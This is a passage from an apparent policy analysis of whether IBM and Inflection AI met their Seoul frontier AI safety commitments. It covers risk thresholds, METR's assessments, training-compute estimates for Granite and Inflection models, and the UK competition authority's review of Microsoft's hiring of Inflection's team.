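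The index awards points for disclosing information, whatever that information shows. A developer that published its data sources, its energy use and a test showing that its model helps amateurs produce a dangerous virus would earn points for all three, even if it released the model anyway. A rival that kept its data secret but promised never to release such a model would earn few points, although its promise is closer to what the Seoul signatories agreed to publish. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had safety frameworks before the Seoul summit, and none scored half as much as IBM.

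One of the 100 indicators covers whether a company discloses risk thresholds, the points at which a model becomes too dangerous. Wan and colleagues found that seven of the thirteen companies do. IBM earned every point for release, including the one for this indicator. That is hard to reconcile with the guide and the February 2025 post, in which IBM states no threshold.

IBM may have disclosed a threshold elsewhere, perhaps in its report for the index, but the companies prepared those reports in May and June 2025, after the Paris deadline. The indicator is also broader than the Seoul promise. It is not limited to severe risks, and it covers levels that trigger extra screening or permit normal use as well as levels that rule out a release. A company could therefore earn the point with a limit on toxic language and none on help with weapons.

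## Whether IBM's documents amount to a safety framework

In a footnote to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR counted IBM's newsroom post among the "similar documents" that companies had published in response to the Seoul commitments. METR is stricter on its list of company policies, where it writes that IBM summarised its existing practices "without publishing a safety framework for managing severe AI risks".

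The Seoul text sets out the contents of a framework in numbered paragraphs, which allows a more exact test. The table compares each paragraph with the February 2025 post, the *Responsible Use Guide*, and IBM's later pages on Granite and its Responsible Technology Board. Some of this material appeared after the Paris deadline, so including it is generous to IBM. "Not found" means these documents do not cover the point, though IBM may have an internal rule that does.

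| Paragraph | What it asks for | What IBM has published | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Risk assessment throughout a model's life | Tests during training, red teaming before release and user feedback afterwards, but no reported tests for help with weapons, help with cyberattacks or loss of control | Partly met |
| II | Thresholds at which severe risks become intolerable | No threshold | Not found |
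| III | Safeguards that keep risk below the thresholds | Data filters, refusal training and Granite Guardian, with no threshold to judge them by | Partly met |
| IV | Steps to take if a model reaches a threshold, including not releasing it | No procedure | Not found |
| V | Investment in assessing risk, and contributions to standards | Open-source testing tools, the AI Risk Atlas and work on data standards, but nothing on setting thresholds | Partly met |
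| VI | Roles, resources and a governance structure under review | The board, the focal points and the Integrated Governance Program | Met |
| VII | Openness about how the company carries out I to VI | Great detail on data and computing power, nothing on II or IV | Partly met |
| VIII | An account of how outsiders take part | An outside red team, an audit and a bug bounty, but no outside review of a framework for severe risks | Partly met |

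IBM's best rating is for governance. Even that rating is lenient, because under paragraph VI the governance structure must carry out the first five paragraphs, and IBM's board has no published thresholds to enforce.

The evidence of outside scrutiny is also weaker than it first looks. IBM announced the audit and the bug bounty with Granite 4.0, well after the Paris summit. It also gave early access to those models to companies including EY and Lockheed Martin, but the companies were testing how well Granite performed in their businesses.

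### Thresholds and the decision to stop

The missing threshold in paragraph II weakens several other rows. Suppose Granite Guardian catches 95% of requests for help with a biological weapon. That might be enough for a model that provides little more than a textbook does, but far too little for one that can guide a beginner through the laboratory work. Without a threshold, nobody can tell which case applies. *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, likewise advises companies to describe the safeguards they plan to apply "at each threshold".

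The December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes several short thresholds. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, watches for a model that would enable someone with only introductory biology experience to develop a biological weapon. On Microsoft's four-level scale of risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a model reaches the second-highest level if, for example, it gives a person with a scientific education meaningful help in developing and delivering a known weapon. People could disagree about words such as "meaningful", but these definitions give testers something to look for. IBM could have added a similar sentence to its post without changing anything else.

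Paragraph IV also depends on a threshold. In it, IBM promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below the threshold, and it has never withdrawn that promise. But IBM has no threshold, so no test result can trigger the promise, and its documents do not identify who would decide to stop or on what evidence.

IBM's ethics board can refuse a project, as it did with the fever-detecting camera. On IBM's responsible technology page, the board's co-chairs, Betsy Greytok and Francesca Rossi, compare governance to the brakes on a car, which "aren't there to stop us" but let the company drive faster. That reasonably describes a review that helps a business unit fix a project and carry on, but paragraph IV also requires a company to be able to halt a model.

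METR did, however, recognise three frameworks without capability thresholds, those of Naver, Nvidia and Cohere. In March 2025, it looked for nine common elements in the twelve frameworks it recognised. It found capability thresholds in nine, conditions for halting deployment in eight and conditions for halting development in seven.

Cohere is the closest comparison with IBM, because it also sells language models to businesses. Its framework covers malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code, and focuses on risks to its enterprise customers. METR found only three of the nine elements in it: protection of model weights, accountability and a plan for updates. IBM could claim accountability through its board, and its February post promises to keep developing its "tools and frameworks". IBM could also point to Guardian as a deployment safeguard, an element METR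 did not credit to Cohere until December.

METR does not explain why it accepted Cohere's text and not IBM's. The most likely reason is that Cohere wrote a dedicated framework for its models, whereas IBM pointed to programmes it already had. The difference between the two texts is smaller than METR's list makes it look. But this counts more against Cohere than in favour of IBM, because Cohere's framework has no threshold or rule for stopping and so also falls short of paragraphs II and IV.

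### Other verdicts on IBM and Inflection

Inflection has no text to compare. METR lists it among the companies that "have not yet published a safety framework", alongside 01.AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI.

The Midas Project, the watchdog behind the Seoul Commitment Tracker, graded the sixteen original signatories by comparing what they had published with each component of the promise. Its press release in Journal of Cyber Policy reports that Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-, and that six companies received an F. The group found risk thresholds vague and incomplete even at OpenAI and Microsoft. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the United Nations' telecommunications agency, the ITU, summarises the tracker as showing that six companies fully met the commitments, four partly met them and six fell short. Evidently a company could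 meet every component and still get a middling grade for quality.

Neither account gives the grades of IBM and Inflection. Inflection almost certainly received an F, since it had published nothing. IBM's grade is less certain. If IBM and Samsung are counted as lacking a full framework, six of the original sixteen had none on METR's December 2025 list, which matches the number of F grades. That suggests IBM also received an F, but the match could be a coincidence.

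Wang and colleagues scored companies on the White House commitments. One of their indicators, directly relevant to the first row of the table, was whether a company's red teaming covered all the dangers named in the commitment, including biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous systems. They gave that point only to OpenAI and Anthropic. This second, independent assessment drew on a broader set of documents than the guide. By its standard, IBM lacked public evidence of such testing at the end of 2024, about six weeks before the Paris deadline.

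IBM's 53.3% is 16 of the 30 points, and Inflection's 36.7% is 11. Both earned four of those points for labelling AI-generated sound and images, a commitment many companies met only because they made no audio or image models. Inflection and Google were the only companies to earn the point for giving their trust and safety teams real authority. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 75.6% of the scores. They blamed much of the disagreement on the vague wording of the commitments.

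Eleven of the sixteen companies, including IBM and Inflection AI, scored zero for securing model weights. The paper gives the average score as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, and the individual scores it reports fit the lower figure. The pledge covers weights before release, so it applies to IBM even though IBM gives its weights away. Before release, a thief could take a model that IBM has not finished testing.

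*MIT Technology Review* contacted the seven original White House signatories a year after they signed, and Wang and colleagues note that only Inflection did not respond.

More recent assessments leave both companies out. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published that December, graded eight developers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud. In the July 2026 edition, seven outside reviewers graded nine developers on 37 indicators, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Axios mentions Mistral as one of the nine, so the institute seems to have added it to the earlier eight. Spending scarce reviewers on the strongest developers is sensible, but it means IBM and Inflection no longer face a regular public grade that might push them to publish.

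### Whether Granite is frontier AI

IBM's best defence is that the Seoul commitments did not cover any of its models. They apply only to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and Granite may never have met that standard.

Training compute gives a first check. A common rule of thumb estimates it as 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the number of operations per parameter for each token: about two to process the token and about four to work out how to adjust the parameters.

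The largest current Granite language model has 30 billion parameters and uses all of them for every token. IntuitionLabs' *IBM Granite 4.2* reports that, according to the model card, IBM made it by further training a Granite 4.1 base model. IBM's *Granite 4.1 LLMs* gives about 15 trillion tokens for the training of that base. The estimate is therefore:

6 × (30 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

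IBM then fine-tuned the 4.2 models on roughly 100 billion tokens, which adds less than 1%. The trillion tokens of synthetic code would add about 7% if they came on top of the 15 trillion. The estimate leaves out reinforcement learning, for which IBM gives no total. The starting point is also somewhat uncertain, because IBM wrote in its launch announcement that it built the models on Granite 4.0. The estimate is still good enough to compare orders of magnitude.

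OpenAI and Anthropic do not disclose how much compute they use, so this comparison relies on older models. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, released in March 2023. That is nearly eight times the figure for Granite 4.2. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens and released it in July 2024. The same formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or fourteen times the Granite figure.

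The gap was wider when the framework was due. A few months earlier, IBM had released an 8-billion-parameter Granite 3.0 model trained on about 12 trillion tokens. That works out at 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a thirtieth of the estimate for GPT-4.

The Seoul definition is about capability, and compute is only a rough guide to that, since better data and methods let a developer reach the same capability with less compute. IBM's *Granite 4.2 8B* page reports that the 30-billion-parameter model scored 66.4% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 33.3% on SWE-bench Pro, a hard test of software engineering. CloudPrice's *Granite 4.2 30B* ranks the model 176th on a general intelligence index and 304th on GPQA. Such rankings often count several versions of one model, so the exact positions mean little, but a model ranked this low does not match the most advanced ones.

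The defence therefore succeeds for the conduct duties, because Granite is not frontier AI on any ordinary reading of the definition and was not in February 2025. The text leaves open whether a signatory without a frontier model still had to publish a framework.

IBM did not use this defence in its February 2025 post. It treated Seoul as a promise it was responding to, and described the Granite guide as covering safety choices "faced by advanced model developers", which suggests that IBM counted itself among those developers.

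IBM has contrasted Granite with frontier models elsewhere, for commercial reasons. IBM's *Granite 4.0 bets big on small models* presents Granite as an alternative to "the trillion-parameter frontier models of rivals". In a Portuguese-language article about its place in a Gartner report, IBM describes frontier models as powerful but expensive to run and hard to adapt, and says customised Granite models can equal or surpass them on business tasks. That claim concerns particular tasks, so it does not make Granite frontier AI in the Seoul sense. IBM could argue that it owed nothing under the Seoul commitments, but it does not do so in either text, and neither mentions the commitments.

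### A framework for a company behind the frontier

If IBM believed that Granite was too weak to pose a severe risk, it could have published a short framework explaining why and naming what would change that assessment. METR has drafted a template for this, *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, meant for developers whose models are well behind the leading ones. METR presents it as an illustration and does not formally recommend it.

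Under the template, a developer may treat a model as safe to release, at least with respect to catastrophic risk, if it passes three checks:

- The model scores below chosen limits on general tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. The developer sets these limits below the best results of early 2024.
- The model also scores below limits on inexpensive tests related to weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research.
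- The developer has not specially trained the model on chemical or biological data.

METR leaves the limits blank for the developer to fill in, but gives reference scores. On ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice test about laboratory procedures, human experts score 79% and GPT-4o scores 57.4%. A cautious developer might set its limit at 40%. If a new model scored 35% and passed the other checks, the developer would publish the result and release the model. If the model scored 45%, the developer would have to start a second, more demanding set of measures.

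Those measures include testing thoroughly for dangerous capabilities and making a serious effort to draw them out. Testers would try further training and better tools, as an attacker with the full weights might. This matters a great deal for IBM, because anyone who downloads Granite has those weights. The developer would repeat the evaluation at least every six months, and whenever it trained a model with at least four times as much effective compute. If it could not rule out a dangerous capability, it would add the necessary safeguards or halt development and deployment until it had them.

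Granite 4.2 might well fail the first set of checks. METR suggests LiveCodeBench, a programming test, as one possible measure of a model's ability to automate AI research. The reference score it gives is 48.8%, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model of mid-2024, and the limit should be well below that. IBM reports 75.8% for its 30-billion-parameter model. The two results come from different sets of problems, so they are not strictly comparable, but the 27-point gap is large.

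That result exposes a weakness in the non-frontier defence, because Granite can trail the leaders of 2026 by a long way and still be better at programming than the best models available when IBM signed. Granite is also improving quickly. Design for Online's *Granite 4.1 30B* (2026) recorded a score of 48.1% on the hardest GPQA questions in May 2026, and IBM reported 66.4% for the model's successor in August, although the two may have used different versions of the test. The template's limits stay where the developer set them, unlike the Seoul definition, which changes as the leading models improve.

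If Granite failed the first checks, IBM would have to look more closely, but the failure would not show that Granite is dangerous. IBM would probably find that Granite gives a would-be attacker little help. METR offers a shortcut that suits a trailing developer. A company can sometimes show that its model lacks a dangerous capability by comparing the model's general abilities with those of a model that has already been tested. IBM could cite published evaluations of a stronger open model and explain why Granite is unlikely to do worse on safety.

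A developer that adopted the template in full would pay for an outside auditor, name a responsible person and accept that a test might delay a release. These are modest demands for a company with IBM's legal staff and testing tools. IBM already runs many of the benchmarks. In the first stage, it would mainly need to add a few tests related to weapons and cyberattacks and a written rule about the results.

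Wang and colleagues criticised the White House for applying identical commitments to companies with very different businesses, and recommended tailoring them. The same criticism is fair of Seoul, where governments asked IBM and OpenAI for the same document. But nothing in the Seoul text prevented IBM from tailoring its own document by writing a pre-frontier framework.

### IBM's case for open models and rules on uses

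IBM might also answer that a threshold for models is the wrong tool. It has long argued for what it calls precision regulation, which IBM Community (2025) describes as "targeted, risk-based, and flexible" law. Christina Montgomery argued for this approach before a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023, asking for rules on specific uses of AI instead of on the technology itself.

This approach has considerable merit. The same language model can summarise meeting notes or help decide who gets a loan, and only the second use calls for strict rules on fairness and appeal. A law on lending decisions also applies to the bank that makes them, whichever model it chose. IBM's customers include banks, telecommunications companies, healthcare providers and governments, many of which already answer to a regulator. IBM's governance programme closely fits this view of risk, which helps explain why the company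 produced so much material on uses and so little on dangerous capabilities.

Precision regulation works less well for the harms the Seoul signatories had in mind. Someone planning a biological attack will ignore a rule against using AI for that purpose, and may run a downloaded model on a private computer where no regulator or supplier can see it. The last chance to prevent that use is before the developer publishes the weights. Precision regulation can coexist with a model threshold, since each covers cases the other misses.

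IBM argues for openness on grounds of both access and safety. In its response to the Seoul promise, the company wrote that everyone can benefit from AI only "when the future of AI is open". It argued that the science of safety is still young and needs a broad community. As evidence of that community, it cited the AI Alliance, which had grown from 50 founding members and collaborators to more than 140 organisations and has a working group on trust and safety.

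Public scrutiny helps with faults that a developer can repair. If outsiders find a prompt that makes Granite produce insecure code, IBM can correct the next version and warn its customers. Scrutiny helps much less with dangerous knowledge, because IBM cannot recall the copies people already have.

Openness gives IBM one advantage. Anyone with suitable hardware can test whether Granite will help with weapons or cyberattacks, without asking IBM's permission or trusting its account of the results. Outsiders cannot test closed models from OpenAI or Anthropic as freely. But these independent tests can begin only after IBM has released the weights.

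## How Inflection stopped competing at the frontier

Inflection would find it much harder than IBM to argue that none of its models ever matched the most advanced ones. In November 2023, Inflection announced what it called the second most capable language model in the world, and four months later released a better one. But by 21 May 2024, when the company signed the Seoul commitments, most of the people who had built those models had left for Microsoft.

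Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman founded Inflection in March 2022, according to *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), a decision by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). Suleyman had co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind, and Hoffman LinkedIn. Inflection's product was Pi, a free chatbot released in May 2023. The company designed Pi as a supportive companion, promoted its emotional intelligence, or "EQ", and ran it on language models that it trained itself.

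Investors including Microsoft, Nvidia and Bill Gates paid for that training. Robison (2024), in *Why Microsoft's surprise deal with $4 billion startup Inflection*, reported that Inflection raised $1.3 billion in 2023 alone. Bloomberg's *Inflection AI Plans Pivot After Most Employees Go to Microsoft* (2024) put the total at more than $1.5 billion, for a company with 70 employees.

### Models close to GPT-4

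Inflection finished training Inflection-2 in November 2023. Inflection AI's *Inflection-2* (2023) reports that the training used 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips and about 10²⁵ FLOP. That compute is nearly four times the estimate for the largest Granite language model of 2026 and about half of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.

Inflection reported that only GPT-4 beat Inflection-2 on MMLU, a test of subjects from high-school to professional level. Inflection-2 also outscored Google's PaLM 2 Large, which used a similar amount of compute, on most of the standard tests. It scored 89.0 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and GPT-4 scored 95.3, but the scores are not directly comparable because OpenAI had used a private set of questions.

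Inflection planned to train larger models on its full cluster of 22,000 chips. If those chips were of the same type and worked as efficiently, a training run as long as Inflection-2's would have supplied:

10²⁵ × (22,000 ÷ 5,000) = 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is about twice the estimate for GPT-4. Inflection aimed much higher, and ended its announcement by inviting engineers to join "as we scale 100x from here". Suleyman predicted models 10 and even 100 times larger within a year, according to Maginative's *Inflection Unveils Inflection-2, Claims New AI Model Outperforms Rivals*. Using 100 times Inflection-2's compute would have occupied the whole cluster for about 23 times as long as the Inflection-2 run, so Inflection would have needed far more hardware and money.

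Inflection released Inflection-2.5 on 7 March 2024. Inflection AI's *Inflection-2.5* (2024) claimed that the model achieved more than 94% of GPT-4's average performance on a range of tests, with 40% of the training compute. The company's first model, Inflection-1, had reached about 72% with 4% of the compute. On a past Physics GRE, a graduate school entrance exam, Inflection-2.5 matched the 85th percentile of human candidates when it answered each question eight times and the most common answer counted.

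The 40% figure must rest on an estimate of GPT-4's training compute. The day after the release, Willison (2024), in *Inflection-2.5*, remarked that he had not known that compute figure was public. The claim is consistent with Inflection's earlier statements. If Inflection-2.5 used the same 10²⁵ FLOP as Inflection-2, the company was assuming 2.5 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, which is close to Epoch AI's 2.1 × 10²⁵. In that case, the improvement came from better data and methods rather than a larger training run.

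Inflection ran these tests itself and compared its model with one that OpenAI had released a year earlier. A competitor told the CMA that Inflection had published only a limited set of results, and that newer models had since done as well or better. Willison named three other models, from Anthropic, Google and Mistral, that had reached GPT-4's class within the previous month.

Even with these reservations, Inflection was one of a handful of companies to come that close to GPT-4, so it is fair to call it a frontier developer in March 2024. It is less clear whether 94% of GPT-4's performance would "match" the most advanced models in the sense used in the Seoul commitments.

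### The safety policy of October 2023

Inflection had also published a safety policy. Before the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023, the UK government asked leading AI companies to describe their policies in nine areas of safety, as its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) explains. Inflection responded with *Our Policy on Frontier Safety* (2023) on 30 October, two days before the summit opened. On 2 November, it joined world leaders and other AI companies at the summit's session on testing, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023).

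Under the policy's most important rule, an in-house safety team reviewed each candidate model, and a model that failed its standards could not launch. Inflection wrote that the team did not answer to the product or technical teams and could delay a launch or scrap a feature even when the decision was unpopular. This may be why Wang and colleagues credited the team with real authority.

The standards covered harmful information, hateful or discriminatory conduct and explicit content, among other things. Inflection described red teaming as central to its evaluations and hired outside experts for it. Mental health professionals tested how the models handled sensitive conversations, a concern for a companion chatbot. Another group of experts was investigating whether the models posed a biosecurity risk. Inflection said it was expanding this work to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear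 risks.

After a launch, the safety team watched for misuse around the clock. Automatic "tripwires" alerted staff on call to suspicious patterns, such as a systematic attempt to defeat the safeguards, and the team could then block the user. The policy also covered:

- training data, all of which the legal team reviewed with the chief executive
- security, including limits on access to code and data, although Inflection kept many of the details secret
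- a bug bounty, then open only to invited researchers, which Inflection intended to open more widely by the end of 2023
- research into the psychological and social effects of personal AI, for publication from 2024
- common standards for marking AI-generated material, particularly to protect children.

Inflection was more specific about severe risks than IBM was in its response to the Seoul promise. It named biological weapons and other weapons of mass destruction as subjects for expert testing, and it had a rule that a bad result would block a release.

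The policy still has no capability threshold. If the biosecurity experts had found that a model could spot the mistake in a failed laboratory protocol, the safety team would have had to decide for itself whether that counted as failing the review, and outsiders could not have predicted the result. The policy also barred only the release of a model that failed the review. Inflection did not promise to stop developing such a model until later, in paragraph IV of the Seoul commitments. METR evidently does not count the policy as a safety framework, since it lists Inflection among the companies without one.

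Inflection also promised to publish a technical safety paper and to release safety documentation with each new model. Three weeks later, when it announced Inflection-2, the company wrote that its safety team rigorously evaluated its models, but it gave no results from those evaluations. The announcement of Inflection-2.5 refers to the company's "extraordinary safety standards" but gives scores only for abilities such as reasoning, mathematics and coding. Inflection may have released safety documentation separately.

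A policy like this also depends on the people who apply it. Inflection lost its chief executive and almost all of its staff less than five months after publishing the policy, so most of the people reviewing any later launch would have been new to the company.

### The deal with Microsoft

On 19 March 2024, twelve days after Inflection released Inflection-2.5, Microsoft announced that it had hired Suleyman, Simonyan and other Inflection employees. The two companies had been negotiating for some time, and the CMA cites a letter of intent dated 1 March, so the deal was already well advanced when the model was released.

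The CMA describes five parts:

| Part | What the companies agreed |
|---|---|
| Job offers | Microsoft offered jobs to Inflection's employees, and the great majority accepted |
| Licence | Microsoft paid for the right to use Inflection's intellectual property as it stood on the date of the agreement |
| Waiver | Microsoft paid Inflection and its shareholders to give up any legal claims over the hiring |
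| Credit | Microsoft enlarged an existing line of credit to Inflection and removed restrictions on its use |
| Transition services | Microsoft agreed to lend Inflection a team of its own former employees for technical support |

Suleyman became chief executive of Microsoft AI, a new division that would develop the Copilot assistant and other consumer products, and Simonyan became its chief scientist. Nadella told Microsoft's staff in *Mustafa Suleyman, DeepMind and Inflection Co-founder, joins Microsoft to lead Copilot* that "several members" of the Inflection team were coming too. The CMA understood that Microsoft had hired almost all of Inflection's team.

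The licence was non-exclusive, so Inflection could still use the technology and license it to others. Microsoft told the CMA that it wanted the licence so that its new employees could use what they knew without the risk of a lawsuit.

The CMA also found that Microsoft had acquired computing clusters, and decided to assess them as part of the deal. It removed the details from the published decision, so it is not certain that the clusters included the 22,000 chips on which Inflection had planned to train its next models.

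The CMA also removed the prices. Observer, citing Reuters, put Microsoft's payment at about $650 million, most of it to compensate Inflection's investors. An unnamed source told Bloomberg that the investors would be "made whole" and would keep their shares. The two reports are hard to reconcile, because $650 million is less than half of what Inflection had raised. If the investors did recover everything, some of the money must have come from elsewhere, perhaps from what Inflection had not yet spent.

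Inflection remained independent and kept Pi, its models and ownership of its intellectual property. Hoffman stayed on its board while also serving on Microsoft's, which Robison identified as a possible conflict of interest. Sean White, who had led research and development at Mozilla, replaced Suleyman as chief executive.

White has played down how much Microsoft took. In Tech Brew's *Inflection's CEO on how the startup has pivoted in the past year*, a March 2025 interview, he stressed that Microsoft had licensed the company's code and intellectual property, made a copy, and received no user data. His account describes the licence accurately but understates the loss of the staff.

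### Why the founders left

The main reason seems to have been money. Suleyman told Bloomberg that Inflection had not found an effective business model. Pi was free, and Microsoft argued to the CMA that Pi had too few users for subscriptions to pay for new models. Inflection claimed a million daily users in March 2024. In the UK, however, Pi ranked tenth of fourteen chatbots by website visits that February, well behind the ninth, and its share was not growing.

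A company in that position would have struggled to pay for a model ten times the size of Inflection-2, let alone a hundred times. The CMA heard that the deal let the team keep working on consumer AI with Microsoft's money, while the remaining company turned to business customers.

Microsoft told the CMA that it saw no benefit in buying the whole company, because it already had Copilot and did not want a second chatbot, Pi's users or another trademark. Robison suggested that Microsoft also wanted to avoid a regulatory challenge, which she thought a purchase was bound to face. The US Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry into Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI that January.

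### Whether a team is a business

The CMA had to decide whether UK merger law applied to a deal in which nobody bought a company. The law covers cases in which two "enterprises" cease to be distinct, and defines an enterprise as all or part of the activities of a business. Buying only "bare assets", such as equipment that was for sale anyway, does not count as acquiring an enterprise.

Following an earlier Supreme Court judgment, the CMA asked whether Microsoft had gained more from the combination than it could have by acquiring the parts separately. It also asked whether the extra value came from the parts having already worked together at Inflection.

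Microsoft argued that it had merely hired people:

- Each employee had resigned and accepted an individual offer, and no minimum number had to accept.
- Some employees had stayed at Inflection or gone to other companies.
- Inflection still owned Pi and its technology, and so controlled their commercial future.
- Inflection's consumer and business products depended on each other, and Microsoft had not continued that combined business.

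The CMA rejected this, reasoning that AI models go out of date quickly, so their intellectual property soon loses its value unless a skilled team keeps developing it. The team is therefore the core of any business that builds such models. The CMA considered the transfer of Inflection's core team and its know-how enough on its own to make an enterprise, and thought the licence strengthened the case.

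Microsoft acquired a team that already had projects, priorities and working methods, so the team could start on Copilot immediately. If Microsoft had hired 70 engineers from 70 employers, it would have had to choose their projects, organise them and wait for them to learn to work together. The CMA found that the team carried on with at least Inflection's consumer work.

The CMA also did not accept that the separate job offers changed anything, because Microsoft had made them only after Inflection agreed to the waiver. It pointed to the transition agreement, which required former employees to help Inflection's new staff. Inflection would hardly have needed that help if it had lost only a few individuals.

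The CMA then had to show the deal was large enough to review. It counted OpenAI's products with Microsoft's because it believed Microsoft could influence OpenAI's policy. On that basis, the combined group received between 60% and 70% of UK visits to the selected chatbots, above the 25% legal threshold. Pi contributed no more than 5%.

That small share also explains why the CMA cleared the deal on 4 September 2024 without a deeper investigation. Microsoft's internal documents seldom mentioned Inflection as a rival, and several competitors knew little about it. Those who commented on emotional intelligence generally thought other chatbots had it too. A potential business customer could not identify anything that made Inflection stand out. The CMA concluded that Inflection had not been a close competitor to Microsoft and was unlikely to become one.

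The clearance does not contradict Inflection's claims about its models, since a company can build a strong model and still have few customers. The CMA also concluded that Microsoft had "substantively acquired" Inflection's ability to develop models and chatbots, and it treated the remaining company as a third party. This finding about the team has wider significance than the clearance because, according to the law firm Weil, the CMA had not previously considered a hiring deal of this kind in practice.

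### Signing two months later

Inflection signed the Seoul commitments nine weeks after the deal. By then, the CMA was asking Inflection for information about what it had transferred to Microsoft.

In *Redefining the Future of AI*, published the day before the signing, White (2024) introduced three new executives: Vibhu Mittal, a former Google scientist, as chief technology officer, and Ted Shelton and Ian McCarthy to run operations and products. He wrote that Inflection would now help organisations use its technology, with chatbot personalities to match their brands. He claimed that its language model was among the five most competent in the world, but did not mention a safety framework or a plan to train a successor.

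White's claim partly supports Inflection's place among the signatories. The company still owned Inflection-2.5, which had come close to GPT-4 ten weeks earlier, so it could plausibly claim to have a model near the frontier. It was much less likely to build another. The CMA reasoned that a model quickly loses its value without the people who know how to develop it. Most of those people now worked on Copilot.

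Inflection had already stopped competing at the frontier when it promised to publish a framework by the following February. The timing therefore also rules out the simplest explanation for the missing framework, that the company was a frontier developer when it made the promise and stopped being one later. Hoffman, who supplied Inflection's statement for Seoul, had been on its board throughout, and both he and White knew who had left when the company made the promise.

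### What Inflection has built since

Inflection first tried to earn money from the model it already had. It offered Inflection-2.5 to other companies through an API, which lets their software send requests to the model. Pi survived, although Robison had described it as "soon-to-be-extinct", but on 26 August 2024 Inflection announced a limit on messages from free users to reduce the strain on its chips. Nine months earlier, the company had expected to train on 22,000 chips.

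In November 2024, White said Inflection was no longer competing to build next-generation models. He qualified this in March 2025, when Tech Brew asked him about such remarks. He said Inflection would not join developers building systems with 500,000 or a million chips, and that the race to artificial general intelligence (AI that equals people across most kinds of work) was a distraction. But he also said Inflection was still producing models with more parameters than its earlier ones, and called the new models "state-of-the-art".

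These statements are compatible because a company can build a model larger than its last one and still fall further behind the leaders, who are building larger models too. Under the Seoul definition, whether a model is at the frontier depends on how it compares with the leaders' models.

The "state-of-the-art" claim is harder to assess. White said the new models had competitive scores and used a mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the model processes each token. He did not give the interviewer a score, a parameter count or a figure for training compute. In 2023, by contrast, Inflection published its training compute and compared its results with those of named competitors.

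White also claimed that Inflection could still train models with hundreds of billions of parameters, which he said Apple, Netflix and Amazon could not do. He said that success at this scale depends on knowledge passed from person to person. The CMA had made much the same point about know-how. If they are right, it is hard to see how Inflection kept that ability after nearly everyone with the know-how left.

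The rest of the interview describes a company that adapts AI for other businesses. Hundreds of customers were paying to use its API. Others, including a wealth management company that could not let client data leave its network, wanted to run the models on their own computers. Inflection had bought two small companies, BoostKPI and Jelled.ai, to help with data analysis and with systems such as email and accounting. It had also partnered with UiPath, whose software carries out routine office tasks predictably.

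By August 2026, Inflection had about 60 employees and had raised no new funding since the deal, according to Observer. That was nearly as many employees as the 70 it had in March 2024, but the leading developers had moved on to training runs that a company of its size could not pay for.

Inflection had also returned to consumer products. On 21 July 2026, Inflection AI (2026) announced Inflection AI Labs, a programme of public experiments and research. The first experiment, Pi Journeys, is a version of the Pi chatbot for people going through a life change, such as becoming a parent or caring for a relative. It takes account of the user's contacts and relationships. The company said that Pi now runs on "custom fine-tuned models" but did not say who trained the underlying models.

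Inflection AI's Labs page, *Shaping the future of Personal Intelligence*, refers to the company's "legacy as one of the original frontier LLM creators". The projects listed there include improvements to fine-tuning, voice features and distillation from the company's own foundation models, but not training a new large model from scratch. Distillation means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one. The smaller model is cheaper to run but usually no more capable than the original.

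On 1 December 2026, Inflection announced that it had post-trained Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super model. Nvidia had already done the most expensive part of the training, and Inflection changed how the finished model behaves. This work is useful for a company that sells conversational skill, but in 2023 Inflection was training its own models from scratch and measuring them against GPT-4.

### Safety at a companion chatbot company

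Inflection's new business has also changed the harms the company is most likely to cause. People who use Pi Journeys may tell it about an ageing parent, a failing marriage or their own distress. A chatbot in that position can give bad advice, reveal private information or encourage someone to depend on it too much.

White told Tech Brew that "really bad incidents" at Character.ai, another chatbot company, had harmed both people and the industry. He argued that Inflection's status as a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose, helps it make choices that are better for society. In the Observer interview, he said he was not interested in virtual boyfriends or girlfriends and wanted Pi to bring people closer to others.

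A customer would have to take these intentions on trust. Inflection AI Labs has promised to publish research and technical papers. Its first report, a study of how consumers use AI, found that they use about two AI tools a day and want systems that understand context and emotion. That may help Inflection design a better product, but the study does not measure whether Pi harms its users.

Adapting another developer's model can still carry severe risks. The adapted model keeps most of the capabilities from its original training, which may include knowledge of biology or computer security, and further training can weaken its original safeguards. In 2023, Inflection had experts investigating whether its models posed a biosecurity risk. The same question applies to the models it adapts, although the original developer may already have done some of the testing.

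## What the commitment requires after a company leaves the frontier

Inflection now adapts existing models, and IBM's Granite models trail the leaders by a wide margin. The Seoul commitments include no clause for a company in either position. Such a company's remaining obligations depend on how one reads the existing clauses, and three readings are defensible. Each starts from the wording and adds at least one step that the signatories left out.

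### No frontier model, no duty

The most lenient reading makes every duty conditional on having a frontier model:

1. Every reference to models or systems in the commitments means frontier models or systems. (Text: the footnote.)
2. The companies promised to develop and deploy "their" frontier models responsibly, and to demonstrate "how they have achieved this" by publishing a framework. (Text.)
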